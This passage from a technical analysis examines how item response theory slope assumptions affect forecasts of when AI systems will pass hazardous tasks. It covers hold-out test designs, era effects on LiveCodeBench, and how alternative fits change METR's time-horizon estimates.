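A system's ability averages over many tasks, so steep and shallow tasks largely cancel out, but a crossing date depends on the slope of one task. The fitted slopes in this study ranged from 0.27 to 8.11, with a mean of 2.72. If ability grew by one unit a year (g = 1), a pass rate of 5% would take 1.1 years to reach 50% at the mean slope, 10.9 years at the lowest and 0.4 years at the highest. These slopes are unsuitable for dating a hazard because they describe refusals, and the extreme ones may be poorly estimated. But they show that two models can rank the systems in the same order and still give crossing dates for a task that are a decade apart.

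Even with a correlation of 0.977, the two models can also give different growth rates. If abilities across all systems have a standard deviation of 1, the part of one model's ability estimates that the other doesn't explain has a standard deviation of about 0.21. If the best systems gain 0.5 in a year, the models' estimates of the gain between two systems released a year apart could easily differ by 0.3, or 60% of the true gain. Fitting a trend through many systems usually averages out most of this difference.

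### A better fit may not carry over

*Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field's statistical framework, notes that a model that explains the data well doesn't always predict well, and calls for criteria such as cross-validation. A study of translated benchmarks gives an example of this.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted both models separately to each translation of the same questions. Separate slopes improved the fit in most cases. But for 250 mathematics questions in 11 languages, rankings of the questions by slope had an average correlation of only 0.10 between languages, compared with 0.48 for rankings by difficulty. Within one language, slopes estimated from each half of the systems agreed well, so sampling noise probably does not explain all of the disagreement between languages. A task's slope may depend as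 much on its wording as on the skill it tests.

### Four ways to hold out data

A hold-out test measures only the kind of prediction that its split requires. Each of the four splits below leaves out a different part of the table of systems and tasks.

**Random cells.** The analyst withholds random results from across the table. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) divides the responses into five equal sets, fits the model to four and adds up the squared errors on the fifth. Luo and colleagues withheld about a tenth of the responses at a time and scored the predictions by log loss. This is the average of −ln p for passes and −ln(1 − p) for fails, where p is the predicted probability of a pass. They note that their result applies only to the same systems and questions.

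This split tests whether a model can fill gaps in the existing results. Suppose only the newest system has passed a hazardous task. If the analyst withholds an older system's failure, the newest system's pass stays in the data and helps set the task's slope. A forecaster working before the newest system's release would not have had that pass.

**Whole task families.** The analyst withholds every task of one type, as METR has also done. This is the right test for forecasting a task that no system has attempted. But the two-parameter model can't estimate a slope for a task without results, so the analyst must assign a typical slope or predict one from the task's design. The test can show whether design predicts slope, but not whether estimating a slope from a task's own results improves its forecast.

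The analyst can withhold whole systems, estimate the task parameters from the other systems' results, and predict the results of the withheld ones. A withheld system has no ability estimate, so the analyst either averages over a distribution of abilities or estimates its ability from a few of its results. This tests whether the slopes apply to systems outside the fit. But with a random split, most withheld systems are less able than the best one in the fit, so the test rarely involves predicting beyond the range of the data.

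**Later systems.** The analyst fits the models to systems released before a cut-off date and predicts the results of later ones. Only this split of the four matches a dated forecast, because the analyst has to use the slope to predict pass rates at abilities above any in the fit.

The choice of which data to hold out can change which method predicts best. Zhang and colleagues compared their full model with simpler predictors. When they held out random cells, the full model had the best AUC, 0.939 against 0.894 for the next best. When they held out a developer's whole family of systems, a simple table of how often other systems refused each prompt in each language had a higher AUC than the full model, 0.863 against 0.834. They did not split the data by date.

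### Scoring the hard tasks alone

In most datasets, a hold-out score depends mainly on cases that are very easy or nearly impossible. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), nine systems made 40 attempts at each of 500 prompts in each of four categories, such as refusing harmful requests and following constraints. The study tested a Rasch model on a random fifth of the system-prompt pairs, using a scale where 0 is no better than predicting 50% everywhere and 1 is a perfect match to the observed pass rates. For refusing harmful requests, the model scored 0.60 on all 500 prompts but only 0.09 on the 306 prompts with an average pass rate between 5% and 95%, so most of its apparent accuracy came from prompts that nearly every system passed or nearly every system failed.

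A made-up example shows how this can mislead a forecaster. At the cut-off date, the best system passes a hazardous task 5% of the time. A year later, a system whose ability is one unit higher passes 10 of 40 attempts. The Rasch model, with a slope of 1, had predicted a pass rate of 12.5%, and the two-parameter model, with a slope of 2, had predicted 28%. The observed result is about nine times as probable under the two-parameter model, a difference of 2.2 in log-likelihood.

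Now suppose the same system also attempts 100 easy tasks eight times each and passes 95% of the time. If the Rasch model predicted 95% for these tasks and the two-parameter model predicted 97%, the Rasch model's log-likelihood on them is about 4.6 higher, enough to make its total higher too. Yet its forecast for the hazardous task was ten months late, while the two-parameter forecast was one month early.

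The easy tasks still belong in the fit, because they help estimate ability, but they should be left out of the score. The analyst also has to choose the hard tasks using results from before the cut-off. Choosing tasks that later systems still fail would favor shallow slopes, and choosing tasks that later systems have started to pass would favor steep ones. Even a choice based only on earlier results is biased, since some tasks look hard only because earlier systems had unlucky runs. New attempts by those systems would correct for this.

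AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so on a single task it can't distinguish between slopes of 0.5 and 5. Log loss on the counts of passes and attempts can distinguish between them, and it severely penalizes overconfident forecasts. For example, one pass on a task with a predicted pass rate of 0.01% lowers the log-likelihood by 9.2.

### A forward-in-time test

A test that matches a dated forecast could run as follows:

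1. Choose a cut-off date and set aside all results from systems released after it.
2. Fit the Rasch model, the two-parameter model and a partially pooled version to the remaining results, and extend each model's own ability trend.
3. List the hard tasks, for example those that the best earlier system passed less than 20% of the time.
4. Predict the later systems' pass rates on the hard tasks.
5. Score the predictions by log loss, and convert each error into months early or late.
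6. Repeat with other cut-off dates.

The analyst should do step 4 twice. The first run takes each later system's ability from the extended trend, which tests the whole forecast. The second estimates ability from that system's own results on easier tasks, which tests the slopes without the trend. If a model does well only in the second run, its slopes are sound and its growth rate is wrong.

The comparison should include the partially pooled fit, since the two-parameter model could do worse than the Rasch model just because its slope estimates are noisy. If the partially pooled fit then beats the Rasch model, the slopes differ in ways that help prediction, and the forecaster should use the partially pooled slopes.

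A single task does little to distinguish the two models. If the earlier example had two passes in eight attempts instead of ten in forty, the evidence would favor the two-parameter model by only 1.6 to 1. The test therefore needs many hard tasks. It also needs several later systems from different developers, because one new system with unusual strength in hacking would make every hacking task look steep. Training on published tasks would have a similar effect.

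The test also checks predictions only as far ahead as the gap between the cut-off and the later systems. A model that predicts well one year ahead may still predict poorly five years ahead, particularly if the task's curve isn't logistic.

A brief literature search found no published test of this kind comparing the two models on AI systems. The evidence for separate slopes in AI data therefore comes from fits that mix older and newer systems, and most of it concerns refusals rather than hard tasks. Evaluators who have kept the result of each attempt and the systems' release dates could run the test on existing data.

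## Checking whether hard tasks improve faster than equal slopes predict

If hard tasks have steeper slopes than the rest, or if newer systems have become unusually good at them, assuming equal slopes will make the forecast dates for those tasks too late. *CurveShift* looks for this error in existing results, rather than predicting the results of later systems as a forward-in-time test would. It compares systems released before and after September 2024 to see whether the newer ones pass more hard tasks than their results on other tasks imply. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early system trained to reason at length before answering, that month.

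### Gains by task length

The study first used METR's results for about 33 systems released up to November 2025. For each range of task lengths, it measured the pass rate's yearly gain in percentage points. It then fitted a single Rasch model with rising ability and calculated the gains it predicts for the newer period.

| Human time for the task | Gain per year before September 2024 | Gain per year since | Rasch prediction since |
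|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 points | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

The fastest gains moved from tasks of one to four minutes to tasks of 15 to 60 minutes. The Rasch model also predicts the fastest gains in the 15-to-60-minute group, and its prediction there is within two points of the observed figure, so the move doesn't necessarily mean that progress had shifted towards harder tasks.

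Steady growth can produce this pattern without any change in slopes. For example, if every task gains 1.5 log-odds a year, the pass rate on a task that starts at 2% rises by 6 percentage points in the first year and 21 in the second.

Tasks over four hours are the exception. Their pass rate rose 21 percentage points a year, compared with the 12.9 predicted by equal slopes. At the observed rate, a 30-point rise would take 1.4 years, instead of 2.3 years at the predicted rate.

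*CurveShift* treats this as the only feature the Rasch model leaves unexplained, but the model's error is larger on tasks of one to four minutes, where it predicts that the pass rate will rise 31.3 points a year and the actual rise was 17. If longer tasks had steeper slopes, one would expect this pattern of slower gains than predicted on short tasks and faster gains on long ones. Careless slips or faulty graders could also explain the slower gains on short tasks, by keeping pass rates there below 100%.

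Another analysis of METR's data gives some support to the simpler reading. If newer systems had improved mainly on long tasks, their pass rates would fall less steeply with task length than those of older systems, and a fit that lets this steepness differ between systems should predict better. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that a fit with one steepness for all systems did better on 11 of 12 measures when whole task families were held out. This is only moderate evidence, since noise in the separate estimates could have hidden a real difference.

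### A steeper slope or a change in newer systems

The extra gain on the longest tasks has two possible explanations. Hard tasks may always have had steeper slopes, so that any increase in ability raises their log-odds more. Or the newer systems may have gained something that helps specifically on hard tasks. *CurveShift* calls the second an era effect. With δ for its size in log-odds, the two explanations fit into one formula for hard tasks:

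logit p = a·θ + c + δ·new

Here, a is the slope of the hard tasks, c is a constant that depends on the task's difficulty, and "new" is 1 for systems released since September 2024 and 0 for older ones.

In a made-up example, an older system with an ability of 0 has log-odds of −3 on a hard task, a pass rate of about 5%. A newer system with an ability of 1 has log-odds of −1.5, or about 18%. The slope and the era effect must together account for the gain of 1.5 in log-odds, and in every row below they do so exactly.

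| Slope a | Era effect δ | Wait from 18% to 50% if the effect was a single jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.0 | 3.0 years |
| 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 years |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 year |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.75 years |

The waits assume that ability grows by one unit a year. The forecasts differ because a slope applies to all future growth in ability, while a single jump in the era effect adds nothing after it happens. If the era effect instead keeps growing at the rate seen between these two systems, which were released a year apart, every row gives a wait of one year.

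The data could separate the two explanations if they included enough systems of different ability from the same period to estimate the slope, and enough systems of equal ability from different periods to estimate the era effect. But newer systems are mostly more able, and older ones fail hard tasks so often that their results provide little information about the slope. When *CurveShift* estimated the slope and era effect together, the likelihood was nearly flat along a line of combinations like those in the table. The estimated era effect changed sign depending on the fit's starting point and how the study wrote the formula.

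Fitting the two-parameter model without an era effect and then looking for unexplained gains doesn't work either. In a simulation with a true era effect of 0.5, this method recovered only 0.016. The rest showed up as higher ability estimates for newer systems and as lower difficulty and steeper slope estimates for hard tasks.

Psychometricians faced the same confusion when testing for differential item functioning, where an exam question favors one group of people. The common Mantel-Haenszel test compares the groups' pass rates among people with similar total scores. Magis and De Boeck (2014), in *Type I error inflation in DIF identification with Mantel-Haenszel*, produced false alarms in simulated data by making slopes unequal and one group more able. Total scores are imprecise, so among people with equal scores, members of the stronger group still tend to be slightly more able, and this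 difference affects pass rates more on steep questions. According to *Effect of Unequal Variances in Proficiency Distributions on Type-I Error* (2005), earlier studies had found these false alarms especially on easy questions with steep slopes. In a Rasch setting, however, Riley found that the false-alarm rate generally stayed within the intended 5%, even with large gaps in ability.

### Pinning the slope on LiveCodeBench

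*CurveShift* therefore fixes the slope at several values in turn and estimates the era effect for each. It uses LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that AI systems answer by writing code without tools. The contests label each problem easy, medium or hard, and these labels don't depend on any AI system's results. The data cover 66 systems and 1,055 problems, with overall pass rates of 83% on the 322 easy problems, 45% on the 383 medium ones and 18% on the 350 hard ones.

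The analysis has four steps:

1. Estimate each system's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, giving them all a slope of 1, and then fix it.
2. Pin the slope of the hard problems at a chosen value.
3. Fit a separate constant for each hard problem and one era effect for all of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other slopes.

Because step 1 leaves out the hard problems, success on them can't raise the newer systems' estimated ability and so hide an era effect.

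| Pinned slope of hard problems | Extra gain of newer systems (log-odds) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +1.35 | 1.15 to 1.58 |
| 0.83 | +0.74 | 0.48 to 0.99 |
| 1.00 | +0.40 | 0.16 to 0.67 |
| about 1.22 | 0 | |

The intervals come from resampling the problems. The figures also include a small correction, because the method produces a gain of up to 0.08 even in simulated data with no real gain.

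With equal slopes, the estimated extra gain on hard problems is 0.40. Each increase of 0.1 in the pinned slope lowers that estimate by about 0.2, so the extra gain disappears if the slope for hard problems is about a fifth steeper than for the others. This rate implies that the newer systems are roughly two units more able on average, so a steeper slope explains much of their advantage on hard problems.

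The study calls equal slopes the conservative choice because it finds no evidence of a slope above 1. It estimates the slope of the hard problems at 0.83. But in its simulation, a fit to the pass counts returned 0.83 when the true slope was 1, so the estimate is weak evidence that the true slope is below 1.

A slope of 1.22 is also plausible. Suppose every problem, whatever its label, requires two independent steps. By the earlier formula for chained tasks, the log-odds of passing would rise 1.40 times as fast as a single step's at an 18% pass rate, 1.20 times at 45% and 1.05 times at 83%. The hard problems would then be about 1.25 times as steep as the average of the other two groups, which is enough to remove the extra gain. This calculation is rough because each group mixes problems and systems with very different pass rates.

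One of the study's checks fits this explanation. With equal slopes and before the correction, the extra gain is 0.72 when only easy problems set the ability scale and 0.32 when only medium ones do. Slopes that rise with difficulty would produce this pattern, but an era effect that is small on medium problems and larger on hard ones would also produce it.

The study also ran a Mantel-Haenszel test, which doesn't assume a logistic curve. Among systems with similar results on easy and medium problems, the newer ones had 1.84 times the odds of solving a hard problem (a difference of 0.61 in log-odds). This supports an extra gain even if the curves aren't logistic, but it is weaker evidence against steeper slopes. If the newer systems in each group are still slightly more able, problems with steep slopes would make that difference in ability look like an effect of era.

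### Repeated attempts and the estimated slope

The lowest pinned slope, 0.55, is close to the estimate an analyst gets after combining a system's attempts at a problem into a single pass or fail, as *BRIDGE* does. On hard problems, nearly every combined outcome is a fail whatever the system's ability, so success varies little with ability and the estimated slope is shallow. In the simulation with a true slope of 1, combining the attempts lowered the estimate to 0.49.

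Combining attempts can instead steepen the curve near a 50% pass rate, as shown earlier, so the net effect depends on the pass rates in the data. For a task that nearly every system fails, a forecaster who uses combined outcomes may estimate too shallow a slope and predict too late a crossing date.

Even full counts contain less information than they would if attempts were independent, because repeated attempts at the same problem tend to have the same outcome. Older systems passed 3.8% of their attempts at hard problems. They solved 7.0% of hard problems at least once in ten tries, compared with 19.6% in a simulation with independent attempts. Repeated attempts on METR's tasks show a similar pattern. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.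 Standard errors that assume independence are therefore too small, and retrying helps an attacker less than that assumption would imply.

The two periods also differed in the number of attempts, with most older systems getting ten at each problem and most newer ones getting one. *CurveShift* gives a pass rate from ten attempts more weight than a single result. If every rate counts equally, the estimated extra gain falls to about zero (−0.05). The study attributes this to bias in the equal-weight method, which returned −0.09 in simulations where the true gain was 0.45. A more direct check compares only the newer systems that had ten attempts with the older systems, and still finds a gain of 0.43.

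More computing time per attempt might have given the newer systems their advantage. The study tested one form of this explanation by crediting the older systems with a hard problem if any of their ten attempts had passed. An extra gain of 0.57 remained, or 0.36 when all systems were credited for any passing attempt. Repeated sampling of up to ten attempts therefore can't be the full explanation, but this doesn't test the effect of longer reasoning within one attempt.

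### The effect on crossing dates

An extra gain of 0.40 log-odds raises a pass rate from 18% to about 25%. If a task gains 1.5 log-odds a year, the extra gain equals about three months of progress. That yearly rate is an illustrative assumption, not a figure from LiveCodeBench, but it is reasonable given the gain of 37 percentage points a year on METR's 15-to-60-minute tasks. A logistic curve rises at most 25 percentage points per unit of log-odds, so a gain that large requires at least about 1.5 log-odds a year.

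The three months matter only if the forecaster predicts today's pass rate on a hard task from results on easier ones. If evaluators have measured the newest system on the hard task itself, its pass rate already includes the jump. The remaining wait then depends on the slope. The table shows this wait for a system that passes 18% of the time, assuming ability grows by 1.5 units a year and the extra gain doesn't continue.

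| Slope of the hard task | Wait from 18% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.8 years |
| 0.83 | 1.2 years |
| 1.00 | 1.0 year |
| 1.22 | 0.8 years |

A continuing gain would have a larger effect. When *CurveShift* replaced the single jump with a steady trend, hard problems gained an extra 1.03 log-odds a year beyond what ability predicted. Adding this to the assumed 1.5 gives 2.53 a year, and the wait from 18% to 50% falls from 1.0 to 0.6 years. A slope of 1.69 would give the same date, so a forecaster who expects the trend to continue doesn't need to know whether it is a slope or an era effect.

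The assumption that the trend will continue is doubtful, though. The systems in the data came out between mid-2023 and mid-2025, and a trend measured over two years may not have lasted. The estimate of 1.03 also assumes equal slopes, and the study gives no interval for it.

### Dependence on OpenAI's systems

The extra gain depends heavily on OpenAI's systems. With equal slopes and before the correction, it is 0.45 log-odds for all 66 systems and 0.15 without OpenAI's 18. At 1.5 log-odds a year, 0.15 equals little more than a month of progress. Removing any other developer's systems leaves the estimate between 0.44 and 0.55.

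Part of the drop comes from the mix of developers in the data. Comparing each developer's newer systems only with its own older ones gives a corrected gain of 0.52 for the four developers with systems in both periods. Without OpenAI, the gain is 0.19, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.51.

The uncertainty also depends on what is resampled. Resampling individual systems gives an interval from 0.09 to 0.60. Resampling whole developers widens it to −0.25 to 0.73, which includes zero and corresponds to anything from a two-month delay to a six-month advance. The wider interval is imprecise because there are only eleven developers, but it is the relevant one for a forecaster who expects a developer outside the data to be the first to build a system that passes a hazardous task.

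The result also comes only from competitive programming. The gain is 0.79 on problems from the Codeforces contest site and 0.30 on those from AtCoder, so it varies even within that field. These problems are short, fully specified and easy to check automatically, unlike an intrusion into an unfamiliar network. *CurveShift* tried to repeat the analysis on mathematics contests from 2025, but each contest had results for at most two systems released before September 2024. Developers have since withdrawn many of the older systems, so evaluators can't collect the missing results now.

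### Scaffolds that change along with the systems

On agent tasks, newer scaffolds are a third possible explanation. A scaffold is the software that gives an agent's language model tools, manages its memory and determines when it stops. Newer language models usually run in newer scaffolds. For METR's tasks over four hours, *CurveShift* found only one newer system that had run in a scaffold used in both periods, and that system wasn't trained for reasoning. The extra gain on those tasks could therefore come from the scaffolds, the language models or the combination.

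*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyzed results from SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and found that the estimated effects of scaffolds spanned 37.6 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for language models. Some of this variation may be due to noise or unrecorded changes, since three submissions with the same scaffold and language model scored 198, 277 and 314 out of 500.

Direct comparisons found smaller differences. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) kept the language model fixed and found that pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial scaffolds with METR's own, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and found that the commercial scaffolds had no advantage. These results make it less likely that the choice among current scaffolds explains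 a large gain. They are weaker evidence about the difference between a scaffold from 2023 and one from 2026.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without making it generally stronger. If a new scaffold mainly helps on hard tasks, for example by keeping better notes during long ones, the results would look like an era effect or a steeper slope, even if the overall score rose only a little.

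A forecast of what complete agents will do treats the scaffold as part of the AI system, so scaffold improvements count as progress. The forecaster still has to judge whether those improvements will continue. Evaluators could test how much the scaffold contributes by taking older language models that are still available and running them in current scaffolds on the same hard tasks. If most of the extra gain appears in the older models too, it came from the scaffold.

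## How far such choices have moved published forecasts

Several published forecasts depend on fitted slopes, and a few of them show how fitting the slopes differently changes the crossing dates. The changes range from a few days to almost two years. Most of these changes come from the slopes of AI systems, or from other assumptions in the fit, rather than from the slopes of tasks.

### METR's slope for each AI system

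As explained earlier, METR predicts a system's pass rate on a task of human time t as σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where h is the system's 50% time horizon and β is its slope. Solving for t at a chosen pass rate p gives the p-horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds with probability p:

**t_p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)**

At 50% the term in brackets is 1, so the horizon is h whatever the slope. At 80% the term is 1/4, so the horizon is a quarter of h if the slope is 1 and a sixteenth of h if the slope is 0.5.

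METR examined how much its results depend on the way it fits these curves in a March 2026 note. Until 3 March, the fit had mistakenly subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the log-likelihood, which acted like a prior centered on a slope of zero and made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

The note concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time, about 12 hours. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it had little data to constrain the upper end of that system's curve, and the fit depended more on its assumptions. METR tried about a dozen alternative methods. Some replaced the logistic curve with one that allows more failures on easy tasks, and others averaged the results at each task length without assuming a formula. Among the reasonable alternatives, the 50% horizon varied by a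 factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon, as a steeper slope would.

The logistic curve for Opus 4.6 is shallow partly because the system failed a few very short tasks. One failure on a task with a predicted pass rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted pass rate of 50%. Maximizing the likelihood therefore flattens the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. By the formula above, the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

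Giving all systems the same slope has a similar effect. The figures below are approximate because they are back-calculated from percentages in METR's note.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Own slope | Slope shared by all systems |
|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 80% horizon | 1.2 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 8.4 hours |
| 10% horizon | 480 hours | 115 hours |

The last row is an extrapolation far beyond METR's longest tasks, and METR doesn't report it. The two fits differ fourfold in this row, which matters for hazards that allow retries.

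METR also tested which version predicts best. For each pair of a system and a task family, it refitted the model without that system's attempts at that family and then predicted them. The shared slope had the lowest error on both measures, squared error and log loss. METR had reasoned that any penalty on the slopes should pull them towards their average. Predictions kept improving as this penalty grew stronger, which in the limit makes all the slopes equal. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* later confirmed the shared slope's advantage on nearly all of its own measures.

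This is strong evidence that METR's data are too noisy to support a separate slope for each system. But it pools slopes across systems, not across tasks, so it doesn't test the Rasch model against the two-parameter model. Neither version can give different slopes to two tasks that take people equally long. METR lists task-specific slopes among the reasonable changes that were infeasible for the note.

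### From a change in horizon to a change in date

Horizons grow roughly exponentially, so a change in a horizon converts easily into time. If every system's horizon falls by a factor k, all crossing dates move later by

doubling time × log₂ k

At a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate, a 1.5-fold change in the horizon moves a date by about 2.5 months and a 2-fold change by 4.3 months. Correcting the penalty moved dates by at most 1.4 months. If switching from separate system slopes to a shared slope affected all systems as it affected Opus 4.6, the date for any horizon would come 2.0 months earlier at 80% success, 2.2 months later at 50% and almost nine months later at 10%.

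These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress. METR agrees that the task distribution is the largest source of uncertainty. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few machine-learning research tasks. This change was slightly larger than the one from changing the shape of the curve.

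The simple conversion assumes that the alternative fit changes every system's horizon by the same factor. However, METR found that its alternatives generally affect Opus 4.6 more than older systems. This uneven effect changes the trend line's slope as well as its height, so distant forecast dates move more than near ones.

Suppose the trend covers systems released over two years, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, and the newest system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. An alternative fit leaves the oldest system's horizon unchanged, lowers the newest's by a factor of 1.5 to 8 hours, and lowers the others in proportion to their release dates. The doubling time then becomes 4.8 months. The table counts 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year.

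| Horizon to reach | Delay if every system falls 1.5-fold | Delay if only newer systems fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.5 months | 3.7 months |
| 1 month | 2.5 months | 4.7 months |
| 125 years | 2.5 months | 10.0 months |

To learn how much a modeling choice changes a distant date, a forecaster therefore has to refit the whole series, not just look at the spread of estimates for the newest system.

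Errors in the human times can tilt the trend in this way. METR estimates that 80% of people's timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best systems. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. This correction hardly changed the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%.

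The correction also removed most of the effect of the slope choice.

| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected for noise | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Own slope | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Slope shared by all systems | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |

The two 50% horizons now differ by 3%, or about five days of progress, and the 80% horizons by about one month. Much of the original disagreement may therefore have come from the same bad data affecting the two fits differently. METR warns against relying on these numbers, because adding a comparable amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the 50% horizon. Even so, an analyst who finds that a crossing date depends heavily on slopes should check the difficulty measure before looking for a better slope model.

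Harder tasks would help more directly. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, followed in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks should constrain the part of the curve where the alternatives for Opus 4.6 disagreed, provided that the new human times are reliable. Reliable times are harder to get for longer tasks, because fewer people finish them.

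### A two-parameter reanalysis of METR's data

A LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fits a Bayesian two-parameter model to METR's results. Unlike METR's model, it gives each task its own slope and its own difficulty. The difficulty depends partly on human time:

bᵢ = α + κ·ln tᵢ + εᵢ

Here α and κ describe how difficulty rises with human time on average, and εᵢ is how much harder or easier task i is than a typical task of its length. The same fit estimates how ability rises with release date. The post uses four shapes for this trend: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and a curve that levels off.

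All four fit the existing results about equally well, with scores in approximate leave-one-out cross-validation that differ by at most about six points. The straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The curve that levels off almost never reaches the long horizons below, so the post gives dates only for the other three.

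| Horizon and trend | 50% success | 80%, task of average difficulty | 80%, random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, linear | Sep 2028 | Feb 2029 | Oct 2030 |
| 1 month, quadratic | Nov 2027 | Feb 2028 | Jan 2029 |
| 1 month, power law | Jan 2028 | Apr 2028 | Jun 2029 |
| 125 years, linear | Jul 2032 | Dec 2032 | Aug 2034 |
| 125 years, quadratic | Dec 2029 | Feb 2030 | Dec 2030 |
| 125 years, power law | Jun 2030 | Sep 2030 | Sep 2031 |

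The last two columns use different definitions of 80% success. The second-to-last column gives the date when a system will pass a task of average difficulty for its length 80% of the time. The last column gives the date when the expected pass rate on a randomly chosen task of that length will be 80%. This date is later because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, and the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. At 50% success, both definitions give the same date.

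METR's tracker shows how much tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of these tasks, six attempts at a task would all have the same outcome only 3% of the time.

On a linear trend, the two definitions give dates 20 months apart for the one-month horizon, February 2029 and October 2030. Their 95% intervals don't overlap, since the first ends in October 2029 and the second begins in December 2029. Yet the post's summary says the difference changes timelines by no more than about a year.

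That remark holds fairly well for the accelerating trends. The gap is 10 or 11 months on the quadratic trend and 12 to 14 months on the power law. In the post's worked example, a reader gives these two trends equal weight and cares about the 125-year horizon, which makes the average gap 11 months. But on the linear trend, the gap is 20 months at both horizons. The random-task horizon is shorter by a constant factor of about 25, and at a constant doubling time systems always take the same number of months to make that up. If growth accelerates, they make it up faster.

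The shape of the trend matters more for distant horizons. At 50% success, a quadratic trend reaches the 125-year horizon in December 2029, 31 months before the linear trend does, but it reaches the one-month horizon only 10 months earlier. The definition of 80% success therefore matters more than the shape of the trend for the one-month horizon, but less for the 125-year horizon. A better slope model would not settle the shape, since all the shapes fit the existing results about equally well.

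The right definition depends on what the forecaster knows. If the forecaster knows only how long a hazardous task takes people, the task is in effect a random one of that length, and the later date applies. If evaluators have already measured systems' pass rates on the task, the forecast should start from those results, which show whether the task is unusually hard.

### The replies from METR

Two people who work on METR's model replied to the post. Thomas Kwa pointed out that METR's results go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The post was then updated with a fit to all the data. The overall results changed little, although a single smooth trend did not fit well around a visible bend at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

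Kwa also disputed the claim that METR's 80% horizons describe tasks of average difficulty. METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, easy and hard, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. He considered METR's method closer to the random-task definition. The post's author conceded that the claim was wrong, but doubted that METR's figure matches either definition exactly.

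One recent system, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, had an estimated 80% horizon of around 110 minutes under the post's average-difficulty definition, 42 minutes under METR's published fit and 5 minutes under the post's random-task definition. If horizons double every 4.3 months, the gap between the longest and shortest estimates equals 19 months of growth.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian model. He agreed that the random-task definition is right, but his 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's, while the post's were far below METR's. If his estimate for this system were also twice METR's, its random-task horizon would be about 84 minutes instead of 5. Two Bayesian estimates of the same quantity, based on similar data, would then differ by about 17 months.

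Barry suspected that the difference comes from tasks whose human times are only expert estimates. He said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. The post uses a single number for how much difficulty varies among tasks with the same human time, so errors in the estimated times make that variation look larger than it is. Barry handled the two kinds of task separately and used only the timed ones to calculate horizons. The post's author found the explanation plausible, and it is consistent with METR's finding that noise in the human times lowers 80% horizons.

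Barry added that if slopes differ between tasks, as they can in any two-parameter forecast, calculating the expected pass rate on a random task requires averaging over the slopes as well as the difficulties. METR's formula doesn't need this step because it has no task parameters to average over.

### Forecasts from BRIDGE and Epoch

Two other forecasts use separate slopes throughout. One is *BRIDGE*, in which Liu and colleagues estimate a slope for each task and partially pool the slopes with hierarchical priors. They forecast that the 50% horizon will keep doubling about every six months, and find a similar rate at 80%. The best system in their data had a horizon of about two hours at 50% success and 40 minutes at 80%.

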